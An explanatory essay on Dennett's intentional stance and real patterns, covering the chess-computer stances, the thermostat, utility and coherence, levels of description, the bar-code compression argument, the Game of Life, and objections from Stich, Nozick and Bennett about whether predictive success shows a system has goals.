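# The intentional stance, real patterns and the level of description at which goals are attributed

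## What are stances, levels of description and coherence?

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named it in 1971 and later built a theory of belief around it. On that theory, a thing has beliefs and goals if treating it as though it had them predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations. People pass this test easily, and most animals and some machines also pass it. "Intentional" here means being about something, as a belief may be about the milk in the fridge, rather than being done on purpose. This sense goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who held that being about something distinguishes mental states from physical ones.

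Anyone who attributes a goal to a system also chooses, often without noticing, how to describe that system, including which words to use, which parts to pick out and how much detail to keep. The same firm may appear to pursue one goal in its annual accounts but seem muddled in its daily email. Philosophers, neuroscientists and economists all call such choices "levels", but they mean different things by the word. "Coherence", the usual word for behaviour that fits together as the pursuit of a goal, also needs explaining.

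### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the idea through a game of chess in which a person wants to predict a computer opponent's next move. The player could take the physical stance, which means predicting a system from its physical state and the laws of physics. This would involve tracing the electrical input through every circuit until a move came out at the printer. It would work in principle, but there are too many variables to do it in practice. People take the physical stance towards computers mostly when something has gone wrong, such as when they predict that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

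The design stance takes much less work. It means predicting a system from what its makers built it to do, or what evolution shaped it to do, on the assumption that it works. A player with a copy of the program can follow the instructions to work out the computer's reply, whatever the chips are made of. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from a glance when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that prediction becomes worthless and only physics will help. The design stance also works for hearts and kidneys, which natural selection shaped.

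By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict in this way. An opponent's best hope was to take the intentional stance, which meant working out the best move, given the rules of chess and the aim of winning, and expecting the computer to play it. The design stance assumes that the machine works as designed, and the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good. A program that handles endgames badly will make blunders that reasoning about good chess cannot predict. The method also fails when several moves are equally good, or when the human is too weak a player to find the move the computer will play. Humans are usually too weak to find a modern chess engine's moves, but they can still predict that it will win.

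The choice between stances is practical and need not be permanent. Dennett points out that the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when revising its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

### From beliefs and desires to a prediction

To predict what a system will do from the intentional stance, a forecaster first treats it as rational. The forecaster then works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. Finally, the forecaster works out what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do, and predicts that the system will do it. Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at a hole on the left and cheese at a hole on the right. The mouse ought to believe that the cat is on the left and the cheese is on the right, and it ought to want food and safety, so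 the forecaster predicts that it will go right. This prediction requires no knowledge of the mouse's brain or its training in mazes.

Dennett gives rules for working out what a system ought to believe and desire. The forecaster credits the system with all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. A person in a crowded room could work out the ratio of spectacles to trousers but normally has no reason to, so the forecaster doesn't attribute a belief about it. A false belief needs a special history, such as a lie from a trusted friend, and that history will itself consist mostly of true beliefs. The forecaster also attributes basic desires (survival, food, comfort, absence of pain) and desires for whatever the system believes will help satisfy them. Finally, the forecaster assumes the system is ideally rational and revises downward as the evidence demands.

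Attributing beliefs and desires is circular, because which beliefs to assign depends on what the system wants, and which desires to assign depends on what it believes. Dennett accepts this, but holds that the needs of survival, the regularities in the behaviour and the assumption of good design constrain the attributions. When a prediction fails, people first revise the information they assumed the system had (he must not have heard) or the weight they gave its goals, and only then doubt that it is rational at all.

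The intentional stance is useful only where it yields predictions that the forecaster did not already have. A forecaster who is free to choose beliefs and desires might seem able to fit anything, a problem Dennett raises with the lectern he was speaking from. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The stance then correctly predicts that it will stay put, but everybody already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to suit. In chess, the stance does yield new predictions. Perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so even a forecaster who cannot name the move can rule out most of the possibilities.

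A correct intentional description does not specify which program a system is running, just as a program does not specify what the chips are made of. Stephen Stich, a critic of the theory, illustrates this in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011) with two imaginary robots taken from Dennett's own work. The first, Ruth, copies the inner processes of a woman called Mary as closely as one likes. The second, Sally, gives the same outputs for the same inputs but computes them by a different method, so the timing of her answers and her slips may differ from Mary's. At the level of everyday action all three behave alike, and the same beliefs and desires predict each of them equally well.

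### The thermostat

Unlike the chess computer, the thermostat is a borderline case. It switches the boiler on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm, and one can say that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that the room is too cold. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, but he thinks they have much less content than this description suggests, because the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other sensors and switches, so all it can "believe" is that something is too high or too low.

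Dennett then imagines giving the device an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for a different job without rebuilding it, and so ties its inner states more tightly to heat and to this particular room. Eventually it becomes natural to speak of beliefs about heat. Dennett sees "no magic moment" at which this happens, only differences of degree, though enormous ones.

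The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, distinguishes animals from the plain thermostat by how much of their behavior a goal unifies. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those episodes, but "it wants food" does. One short mechanical explanation already covers everything the thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds no further unity.

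Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, proposes a sharper test in which the thermostat's output is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat signals for heat, which turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder still. The thermostat steers the room toward 20 degrees only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. Someone who relied on the thermostat's goal to predict the rewired room's temperature would get it wrong, while an engineer with the wiring diagram would get it right. So the intentional stance works on a thermostat in its normal installation, but the design stance works just as well there and better outside it.

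### Preference, policy, utility and coherence

Levine's September 2026 survey, which invites mathematicians to work on AI safety, is a sign that AI researchers have begun to want more than an informal notion of goals. Levine remarks that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine places a thermostat, a chess engine and a human on one scale of agency, asks what increases along it, and calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure either in a machine. Most of the existing vocabulary for such definitions comes from economics and decision theory.

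A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The thermostat's policy is to switch the boiler on with probability 1 below 20 degrees and to switch it off otherwise. A policy describes what a system does or would do, but includes no goal.

An agent's preference between two outcomes, A and B, is whether it prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, and the agent is said to maximise this number on average. In the modern notion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preference comes first and the theorist constructs the utility function to reflect it, whereas early economists thought of the number as an amount of pleasure. For a finite set of options, a matching function exists exactly when the preferences are complete (the agent can compare any two options)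 and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), according to course slides from Simon Fraser University.

Most choices involve chance, and for these one needs expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. If a gamble L gives outcome ω with probability L(ω), then

EU(L) = Σ L(ω) × u(ω),

with the sum running over all the outcomes. Say a chess player assigns 1 to a win, 0.6 to a draw and 0 to a loss. A risky line of play that wins half the time and loses half the time has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A certain draw is worth 0.6, so the player should take the draw, and should gamble only when the chance of winning exceeds 60 per cent.

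The classical answer to why anyone's choices should follow such a formula is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine explains for newcomers. The theorem assumes that preferences between gambles meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity rules out abrupt reversals when probabilities change slightly. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them. An agent whose preferences meet all four conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The function's values are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The "as if" matters because the theorem does not require these values to exist anywhere inside the agent.

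Choices are coherent if they fit one stable ranking of outcomes, stated at a given level of description. The standard example of incoherence is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function for this agent would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) examines the classic objection that such preferences cost the agent money. Starting with A, the agent pays a penny to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again but is three pennies poorer, and the same trades can be repeated.

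### Four things that "level" can mean

The definition of coherence ends with the phrase "at a given level of description", which writers on the subject use in at least four ways.

In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, List (2022) informally defines a level of description as a system of concepts for describing or explaining the world. Psychology, for example, uses the concepts of belief and desire, while physics uses those of particle and field. Dennett's stances are levels in this sense, each with its own vocabulary and assumptions. Such levels need not form a single hierarchy, since biology and geology may both be at a higher level than physics without either being higher than the other.

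Neuroscientists are more likely to think of the levels described by David Marr, who studied vision and argued that one must understand any information-processing device in three ways. Marr (1982) explains them with a supermarket cash register. The computational level states what problem the device solves and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not matter, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and a refund cancels a purchase. Together, those rules define addition. The algorithmic level describes how the device represents information and what steps it follows. For example, the register may use decimal digits and add them from the right, carrying where necessary. The physical level describes the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register using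 different hardware.

Marr regarded the levels as only loosely connected, with a wide choice at each. An earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), describes four levels rather than three, with a separate level for mechanisms such as adders and memories, above the transistors or neurons that make them up.

Marr's computational level and the intentional stance both concern what a system is for and leave out how it works, but they are not equivalent. The cash register can be described at the computational level by the theory of addition, without attributing any beliefs to it. The design stance covers several levels of detail. Dennett allows a designer to divide the chess computer into strategy-generators, into multipliers and dividers, or into transistors and switches, and counts all of these as design descriptions.

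List argues that parts and wholes are a poor guide to levels in general, so the fact that neurons make up a person and people make up a firm does not by itself put the firm at the highest level. In an example from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, a slab of marble is not on a higher level than the smaller pieces of marble in it. A computer has both physical and computational properties, so the computer itself does not belong to any single level. When we attribute goals, the size of the thing we describe and the vocabulary we use can therefore vary independently. One can take either the intentional stance or the physical stance towards a firm, and the same is true for each of its employees.

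The remaining sense is grain, which is how finely a description separates outcomes and moments. List makes this exact by partitioning all the possibilities into classes and ignoring differences within each class. If one description merges classes that another keeps separate, the first is coarser and describes the macro level, while the second describes the micro level. Descriptions can also be finer or coarser in time. A minute-by-minute record of a heated room may show the temperature varying between 19 and 21 degrees, while the daily average stays at 20.

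How finely outcomes are described affects the money pump argument. *a confusion about preference orderings*, an online post, points out that the argument assumes a description coarse enough that past trades make no difference to what the agent prefers now. If the agent does care how it came by A, then "A, kept from the start" and "A, after three trades" are different outcomes, and the trades may never bring the agent back to the outcome it started with.

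Whether a system can be coherent at one level and incoherent at another may well depend on what "level" means. If levels differ in grain, the answer depends on which differences between outcomes the description keeps. If they are parts and wholes, it depends on how the parts' choices combine, as when the choices of many employees combine into the choice of a firm. If they are Marr's levels, it depends on whether a system that computes the right thing must also compute it in a sensible way, or whether its steps need only be resource-rational, meaning that they make the best use of limited time, memory and computation.

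Dennett's theory relies heavily on prediction and, in later work, on compression, the idea that a real pattern allows a shorter description of the data. But when levels of description disagree, predictive accuracy alone is not enough to justify choosing the one that attributes goals. A physicist with unlimited computing power could predict every move of a chess computer without mentioning checkmate.

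## In what sense can a goal be a real pattern?

Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a goal can be a convenience and still be real. A physicist could predict a chess computer's moves without mentioning checkmate, but people who can't do the physics can use the computer's goal instead. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, so nobody can find it by cutting an object open, but physicists use it to make correct calculations. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, is defined just as precisely, but no science has any use for it.

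Dennett needed a test to separate useful abstractions from useless ones, and he took it from information theory, which measures how many bits a message takes. The abstractions he cared about were regularities in behaviour. *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace, 2024) summarises his view as holding that beliefs are patterns in a system's behavioural dispositions, meaning what it does and what it would do in other circumstances.

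### Six frames of dots

Dennett starts with six small pictures, frames A to F, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. One program printed all six by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, starting with black. This gives five black squares with white gaps between them, a pattern Dennett calls "bar code". The program also printed some dots in the wrong colour at random, and only the amount of this noise was set differently from frame to frame. It ranges from 1% in frame D to 50% in frame F, according to Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*. Frame D is nearly perfect, while in frames A and C, at 25%, the squares show through heavy speckle, and frame F looks like static.

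Dennett thinks a pattern must be something that an observer could in principle recognise, so he denies that frame F contains a bar code nobody can see, even though the same program made all six frames. To make "in principle" exact, he imagines sending a frame to someone who hasn't seen it. The sender can always transmit the bit map, which lists the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random when no description of it is shorter than such a list. Dennett accordingly says that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

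Naming the pictures A to F and sending a single letter would be cheating, because the code has to work for any frame that comes up, and there are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames. Names for all of them would have to be about 900 bits long, so sending a name would take about as many bits as sending the frame itself.

The test does not depend on anyone finding the pattern, which matters because people are unreliable at spotting patterns. Hardly anyone would notice the bar code in a noisy frame rewritten as hexadecimal digits, because each digit stands for four dots and groups of four don't line up with runs of ten. People also make the opposite mistake. The philosopher of science Tyler Millhouse told the Santa Fe Institute that human pattern-finders are "on a hair-trigger" and may see patterns in a system that has none.

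An example in Gładziejewski's *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest* (2025) shows, perhaps unintentionally, how easy it is to miss a pattern. Gładziejewski compares three descriptions of the string 0110111001101110, counting the digits in each description plus one bit for every digit it gets wrong. "Repeat 01" takes 2 + 10 = 12 bits, "repeat 01101111" takes 8 + 2 = 10, and copying the string out takes 16, so the 10-bit description is the shortest of the three. But the string is 01101110 written twice, which takes 8 bits by the same count. Gładziejewski notes that the length of the shortest description is not computable, so no general method is guaranteed to find that description.

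Frame F may have a pattern that nobody would spot. Dennett points out that a computer's "random" numbers come from a short program. Anyone with that program and its starting number could reproduce the noise exactly. For a large enough picture, describing the frame this way would take far fewer bits than the bit map. The pattern would be real, but it would include the noise as well as the bar code.

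### What the noise costs

A sender who uses the bar code must state the pattern and then correct it. Dennett's description of frame D lists the wrong dots by number. A number between 1 and 900 takes about 9.8 bits, so nine wrong dots take 88 bits. At 10% noise this method needs 883 bits, hardly fewer than the bit map, and at 25% it needs more than twice as many as the bit map. If this were the only way to correct the pattern, the bar code would not be real in frames A and C, even though anyone can see it there.

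A better code uses shorter signals for likelier events. In the best possible code, an event with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. With 25% noise, a dot that fits the bar code costs 0.415 bits and a dot that breaks it costs 2 bits. The whole frame then costs 675 × 0.415 + 225 × 2, or about 730 bits. For any noise rate p, the corrections to 900 dots cost

900 × H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

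H(p) is the binary entropy of the noise rate, the average number of bits needed per dot.

| Noise rate | Listing wrong dots by number | Best code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 bits | 73 bits |
| 10% | 883 bits | 422 bits |
| 25% | 2,208 bits | 730 bits |
| 50% | 4,416 bits | 900 bits |

The message must also state the pattern itself. If that takes 30 bits, the total is 760 bits at 25% noise, which is still shorter than the bit map, but 930 bits at 50% noise, which is longer. The saving disappears at a noise rate of about 39%. In a picture with 90,000 dots, the pattern would still take only 30 bits to state, and the bar code would save bits until the noise reached almost 49%. A faint regularity can therefore fail the test in a small sample and pass it in a large one. The same should be true of goals. One game by a very weak chess player may be as easy to describe as a list of moves as it is to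 describe as an attempt to win, while a thousand games by the same player may show the attempt clearly.

The better the bar code predicts the dots, the shorter the code is. Someone who used the bar code to bet on each dot would win three times in four at 25% noise and half the time at 50%. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, counts prediction as a separate criterion in Dennett's paper, since a real pattern must also hold in data that nobody has yet seen. A regularity that compresses a past record and then stops meets the compression criterion but not the prediction criterion. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses both criteria to distinguish understanding from memorisation. If a system only memorises, its description grows with the number of examples and compresses nothing. By the same reasoning, an observer who had to add a new desire to explain each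 new action would not have found a goal, because the desires would only list the actions at greater length.

People often don't need an exact copy of a frame. The phrase "bar code with 25% noise" takes very few bits and fits frames A and C equally well, though their wrong dots are in different places. How much noise to accept in return for a simple pattern depends on the user's purpose.

McAllister objects that neither criterion can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any data set is the sum of any pattern and a suitable remainder, so it contains infinitely many patterns. The noise partly determines which pattern compresses the data best. If one cause keeps producing its pattern while the causes around it change, a bogus pattern may compress the new data better than the genuine one. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

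This goes too far, because most 900-dot patterns are random and would take about 900 bits to state, so they save nothing and Dennett's test excludes them. But McAllister is right that the test does not identify causes. The same recipe produced frames D and F, yet the bar code passes the test in one and fails it in the other. Dennett was asking whether a given set of data contains a usable pattern, which is a more modest question than what produced it.

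### A chess player made of cells

Dennett moves from patterns of dots to goals using the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented. The game has no players. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either ON or OFF, and time advances in ticks. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are ON. If exactly two are ON, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are ON, the cell is ON at the next tick. Otherwise, it is OFF.

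In a horizontal row of three ON cells, the middle cell has two ON neighbours and stays ON, while each end cell has only one and goes OFF. The cells just above and below the middle each have three ON neighbours and come ON. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again. Anyone who keeps applying the rule can predict every later state of the grid exactly, so the physical stance works perfectly here.

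A glider is a configuration of five ON cells that reappears after four ticks, one cell further along the diagonal. The cells themselves are fixed squares that only switch ON and OFF, but an observer who keeps track of gliders can predict that this one will be 100 cells further along in 400 ticks if nothing gets in its way. Another configuration, called an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then return to its own shape. Dennett compares describing the grid in terms of gliders and eaters to the design stance. It is much quicker than applying the rule to every cell, but its predictions need qualifications such as "usually", because stray debris can break a glider or an eater.

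Such parts are enough, in principle, to build a universal Turing machine, a device that can run any computer program. Streams of gliders can serve as its tape. William Poundstone, who wrote a book on Life, calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal Turing machine would need about 10¹³ cells. The screen would be three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide, and the machine would look like a hazy glow from far enough away to see all of it. Since a universal machine can run a chess program, Dennett supposes that this one is playing chess against itself.

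| What the observer tracks | What becomes predictable | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Every later state of the grid | Nothing, but the calculation covers trillions of cells at every tick |
| Gliders and eaters | Where objects will go and what happens when they meet | Debris breaks an object |
| Symbols and machine states | The next steps of the program | Debris breaks the machine |
| Chess positions, possible moves and the aim of checkmate | The likely next move | The program plays badly, or debris breaks the machine |

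The chess description also yields predictions about cells. An observer who knows which glider streams stand for which moves can translate "rook takes queen" into a prediction that a particular stream will emerge. Dennett compares finding White's best move in your head with computing the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. He thinks we save just as much work when we predict people this way. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if you throw a brick at him, but nobody could do it by tracing light from the brick to his eye and then signals through his nerves.

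Physicists also use much shorter descriptions of this kind for real systems, not just toy ones like Life. Wallace considers a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across. It holds about 10²⁴ atoms, and describing them all takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers for their positions and velocities. A few smooth functions for density, pressure and temperature are enough to describe the fluid. The smooth fluid appears nowhere in the list of atoms, but Wallace counts it as real because theories that include it explain and predict so well. Physicists can derive the equations for the fluid from the behaviour of the atoms, and for thin gases they have calculated its properties and matched the data. Only fragments of such a derivation exist for beliefs and goals, so the example shows that Dennett's position makes sense, but not that it is true of minds.

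### Order without an orderly process inside

The bar code came from a clean process with noise added afterwards. If goals arose in that way, we might find the goal itself behind the noisy behaviour, written out somewhere in the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a view of this kind. He thought beliefs and desires were sentences in a "language of thought" in the brain, and that slips and distractions obscured their effects.

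Dennett drew a second set of frames to show another way such a pattern could arise. This time the program scattered black dots around five centres in each row, thickly near each centre and thinly further out, so that the picture had five dark smudges and no edges. It then picked vertical strips of three dots at random and gave all three dots in each strip the colour of the majority. After many rounds the speckle thinned out and fairly sharp edges appeared. The result looks much like the bar code, although no step specified a row of squares.

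Brons explains the difference by comparing two kinds of noise. Interference on a telephone line disturbs a signal that was clean when it was sent, whereas the hiss on a sound recording has been there from the start. Brons thinks Dennett's argument depends on the second kind, where the pattern is an idealisation of something that was always noisy. Otherwise it would make little sense to ask whether the pattern is really there.

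Dennett argues that selection can do in living things what the majority votes did in the frames. Birds' wings respect the principles of aerodynamics, though no bird represents those principles. Wings that worked badly disappeared, and what remains looks as if someone had applied the theory. Similarly, a system that evolves or learns may come to follow a rule of thought that a good designer would choose, without ever representing the rule. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had made a related point about practical reasoning in 1957. She thought it absurd, in general, to read Aristotle's account of such reasoning as a record of mental events, but valued it as a description of an order present in intentional action.

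Dennett and the philosopher Paul Churchland add that language makes beliefs look tidier than they are. A speaker has to put a complicated inner state into separate words, and those words draw sharp distinctions that the state may lack.

Edges fall almost exactly on every tenth dot in the bar code frames, and often a dot to either side in the other set, so a careful observer could work out which process made which set. Dennett argues that the observer may still sensibly call both sets bar code. His example shows that order can arise without an orderly process behind it. It leaves open how brains produce order, and Dennett says he wants to show only that his view is quite possibly right.

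### Five views of belief

Dennett calls his own view mild realism and places it among four others. The dispute is about whether beliefs are as real as electrons or centres of gravity. He leaves aside the older question of whether any abstract object exists.

Fodor is the strongest realist of the five. He took beliefs to be things in the head, as cells and viruses are things in the body, so the pattern people see in behaviour is real for him only if it reappears, more clearly, in the structure of the brain. Dennett replies that selection could produce the same predictive success without any such structure, and that Fodor's view goes beyond the evidence.

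Donald Davidson, like Dennett, located the pattern in behaviour. He compared two interpretations of the same person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates how much interpretations can differ, because two of them may predict different actions with no further fact to settle which is right. Because he accepts that possibility, his realism is milder than Davidson's.

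For Richard Rorty, the pattern was only in the eye of the beholder. Talk of beliefs might seem successful because the people who use it encourage one another. Dennett replies that astrology's followers also see elaborate patterns and encourage one another, but while people have made money by selling astrology, nobody has become rich by betting on its predictions. Someone who bet on predictions from beliefs and goals would win, and mutual encouragement can't explain that success because it doesn't affect the result of a bet.

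Churchland denied that beliefs exist and expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better than the one they describe that scientists would stop talking about beliefs. Dennett calls this expectation a hunch. He grants that a full description of the brain would predict much of what the intentional stance leaves as noise, but such a description may be so close to the bit map that hardly anyone could use it.

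Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, thinks this understates Churchland's case. Churchland wanted an explanation with no gaps, however long it took to reach, so the ease of a shorter description would give him no reason to prefer it. Champagne still sides with Dennett, because every science compresses. Newton's laws replace an endless list of planetary positions with a few equations and leave out a great deal. If leaving things out disqualified a description, neuroscience would be ruled out along with psychology.

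Dennett declines to say whether his view is a kind of realism or instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are only useful tools for prediction. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, finds the notion of a pattern too weak to support realism about the mind, and complains that Dennett avoids saying exactly how the intentional level relates to the physical levels. The complaint has some force, because although natural selection explains why behaviour might be orderly, Dennett gives no account of how a particular belief depends on a particular brain.

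### Can a pattern cause anything?

Dennett thinks a goal can cause what a system does even if the goal is only a pattern in that behaviour. Some readers of a draft took him to deny this, and he replied in a footnote with the example of a restaurant that puts up a "Free Lunch" sign. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour of the lettering makes less difference than changing what passers-by take the sign to mean. Belief is therefore the right level at which to predict and explain the crowd, and Dennett concludes that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power.

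Prediction alone would not establish causation. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause it. The restaurant is a better case because someone can intervene, by changing the sign's wording or moving it, and see whether the crowd changes. Dennett mentions this kind of test, and his argument depends on it more than on the success of the predictions.

In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman doubts that the Game of Life can support the point. He thinks that gliders and eaters are "not genuinely causal", since the cells do not really interact and the mechanism that drives them is hidden in the computer running the program. Living things, by contrast, have to exploit physical and chemical mechanisms to survive. He also objects that gliders show up in only one kind of data, the states of the cells, whereas scientists accept an object when independent kinds of measurement agree on it,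 as they do for temperature. A person's goals meet that standard better than a glider does. Hunger, for example, shows in what people say, what they will pay for a sandwich and which way they walk, while the only evidence for the goals of the chess player in Life is its moves.

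## Does predictive success show that a system really has a goal?

For Dennett, the moves of the chess player in Life are evidence enough of what it wants. He argues from successful prediction to the possession of beliefs and goals. His argument has three premises:

1. Treating the system as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations.
2. This success is an objective fact about the system, and does not merely reflect the limits of whoever is predicting.
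3. Having a goal takes nothing more than this: the goal appears in the most predictive interpretation of the system as a rational agent.

If all three are true, the chess player really does want to win.

### Do people behave as rational agents would?

Dennett's forecaster starts by assuming ideal rationality, and blames a failed prediction on missing information or an unexpected desire. Stich thinks this misdescribes what people do. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich concludes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is a cheat.

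Suppose an astronaut sets the controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. He may have made a mistake while working out the setting by hand, or forgotten to allow for an asteroid that he could see through the window. Both explanations attribute beliefs to him along with a failure of reasoning, and an ideally rational agent has no such failures. Desires raise a similar problem. When a man with a severe chocolate allergy buys a bar and eats it, knowing that a week of painful hives will follow, he plainly wants it even though he ought not to.

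Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings, which he calls the hard line and the soft line. On the hard line, talk of beliefs and desires breaks down when somebody reasons badly, and the forecaster must use the design stance instead. Stich answers that only strange mistakes have this effect. He imagines Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. If Otto says he knew the rule, saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to give the order, we start looking for a hidden motive. We don't do this when someone miscalculates his bank balance.

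Dennett also appeals to evolution, which he expects to have made animals mostly rational. Stich objects that natural selection rewards useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after eating something may benefit from avoiding all similar food, even if it then holds many false beliefs about what is poisonous. Dennett could define rational thinking as whatever selection favours, but then people predicting an animal's behaviour could no longer rely on logic or decision theory. They would have to study the animal's physiology and history, which the intentional stance was supposed to make unnecessary.

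On the soft line, the forecaster starts with the ideal agent and adds particular defects, such as a poor memory, until the predictions fit. Dennett once compared this to a rule that a game of chess is legal if it contains no more than k illegal moves. But the defects need not be arbitrary, since anyone can find out which sums the boy gets wrong. Stich prefers the soft line to the hard one, but he would drop the ideal and compare other people with ourselves. That explains why we are puzzled by exotic mistakes but not by familiar ones. The comparison helps less with machines, which often make mistakes no person would.

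The argument from prediction requires only the soft line. Its first premise can allow for defects, as long as a goal and a manageable list of defects together predict behaviour better than we could without the goal.

### Martians who know all the physics

In an objection to Dennett, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who are vastly more intelligent than us and understand us as completely as a good engineer understands a thermostat. They can calculate the Dow Jones index days ahead from particles alone, so they never need to attribute a belief or a goal to anyone. If having goals means being predictable in terms of goals, then perhaps we have them only for observers who can't calculate the physics fast enough.

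Dennett replies that these Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and can predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone and each vibration of his vocal cords. He could have placed the order in countless other ways, and so could countless other people, without changing what the market did next. Dennett compares Martians who don't realise this to someone who doesn't understand an engine because they don't realise that many different devices could serve as its spark plugs.

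The Martians could use physics to calculate what would have happened if the broker had used another finger or another telephone, and eventually notice that a huge variety of movements led to the same trades. They would then have discovered the class of events that we call ordering 500 shares. The pattern exists even though their computing power lets them make predictions without using it.

Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian, who both listen as Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate, among much else, that the car will brake at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision.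 The human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

Dennett admits that this story has a flaw, because a Martian who bets against a human already treats that human as having beliefs and wanting to win. He thinks the flaw is instructive, because beings that observe, predict and communicate cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves. A member of his audience in Oxford also objected that a Martian whose calculations included the human would have predicted the human's prediction, and so would not be surprised by it. Dennett answered that the Martian would still be baffled that someone who knew so little about the traffic could get the answer right.

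The Martian example does not refute the second premise, because whether the intentional stance would work does not depend on whether anyone chooses to take it. The reply is less informative about goals in particular. The many ways of ordering shares form a real class, but so do the many kinds of spark plug, which have no goals.

### Which patterns are patterns of wanting?

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposes a unity condition, under which we may attribute wants and thoughts only when doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. The condition is his answer to why anyone should explain an animal's movements by its goals when chemical explanations go deeper and can be more precise. Dennett sometimes justifies explaining by goals on the ground that we don't know the chemistry. Elsewhere he writes as though people need no justification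 because they may take whatever stance they like, which allows even thermostats to count as having goals.

Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. Saying that the creature wants food adds nothing, because one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement. Now suppose that another creature's surroundings and movements both vary from one occasion to the next. The surroundings have in common only that the creature can do something to get food, and the movements only that they get it food. Then no description that leaves out food will cover these episodes and no others. To allow for mistakes, Bennett requires only that the surroundings resemble, to the creature's senses, ones in which food is available, so a creature that snaps at a fly-sized piece of bark may still be after food.

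The unity condition also helps to decide which goal to attribute. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry and its companions climb trees. The monkey may have wanted them to climb, or to believe that a leopard was nearby. Evidence for the second goal would come from occasions when another response to a leopard made more sense than climbing, and the cry produced that response.

The thermostat, with its single rule, fails this test. John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, was more generous. In a 1979 paper on ascribing mental qualities to machines, he held that an attribution is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He thought attributing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but not very useful, because people understand thermostats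 well without it.

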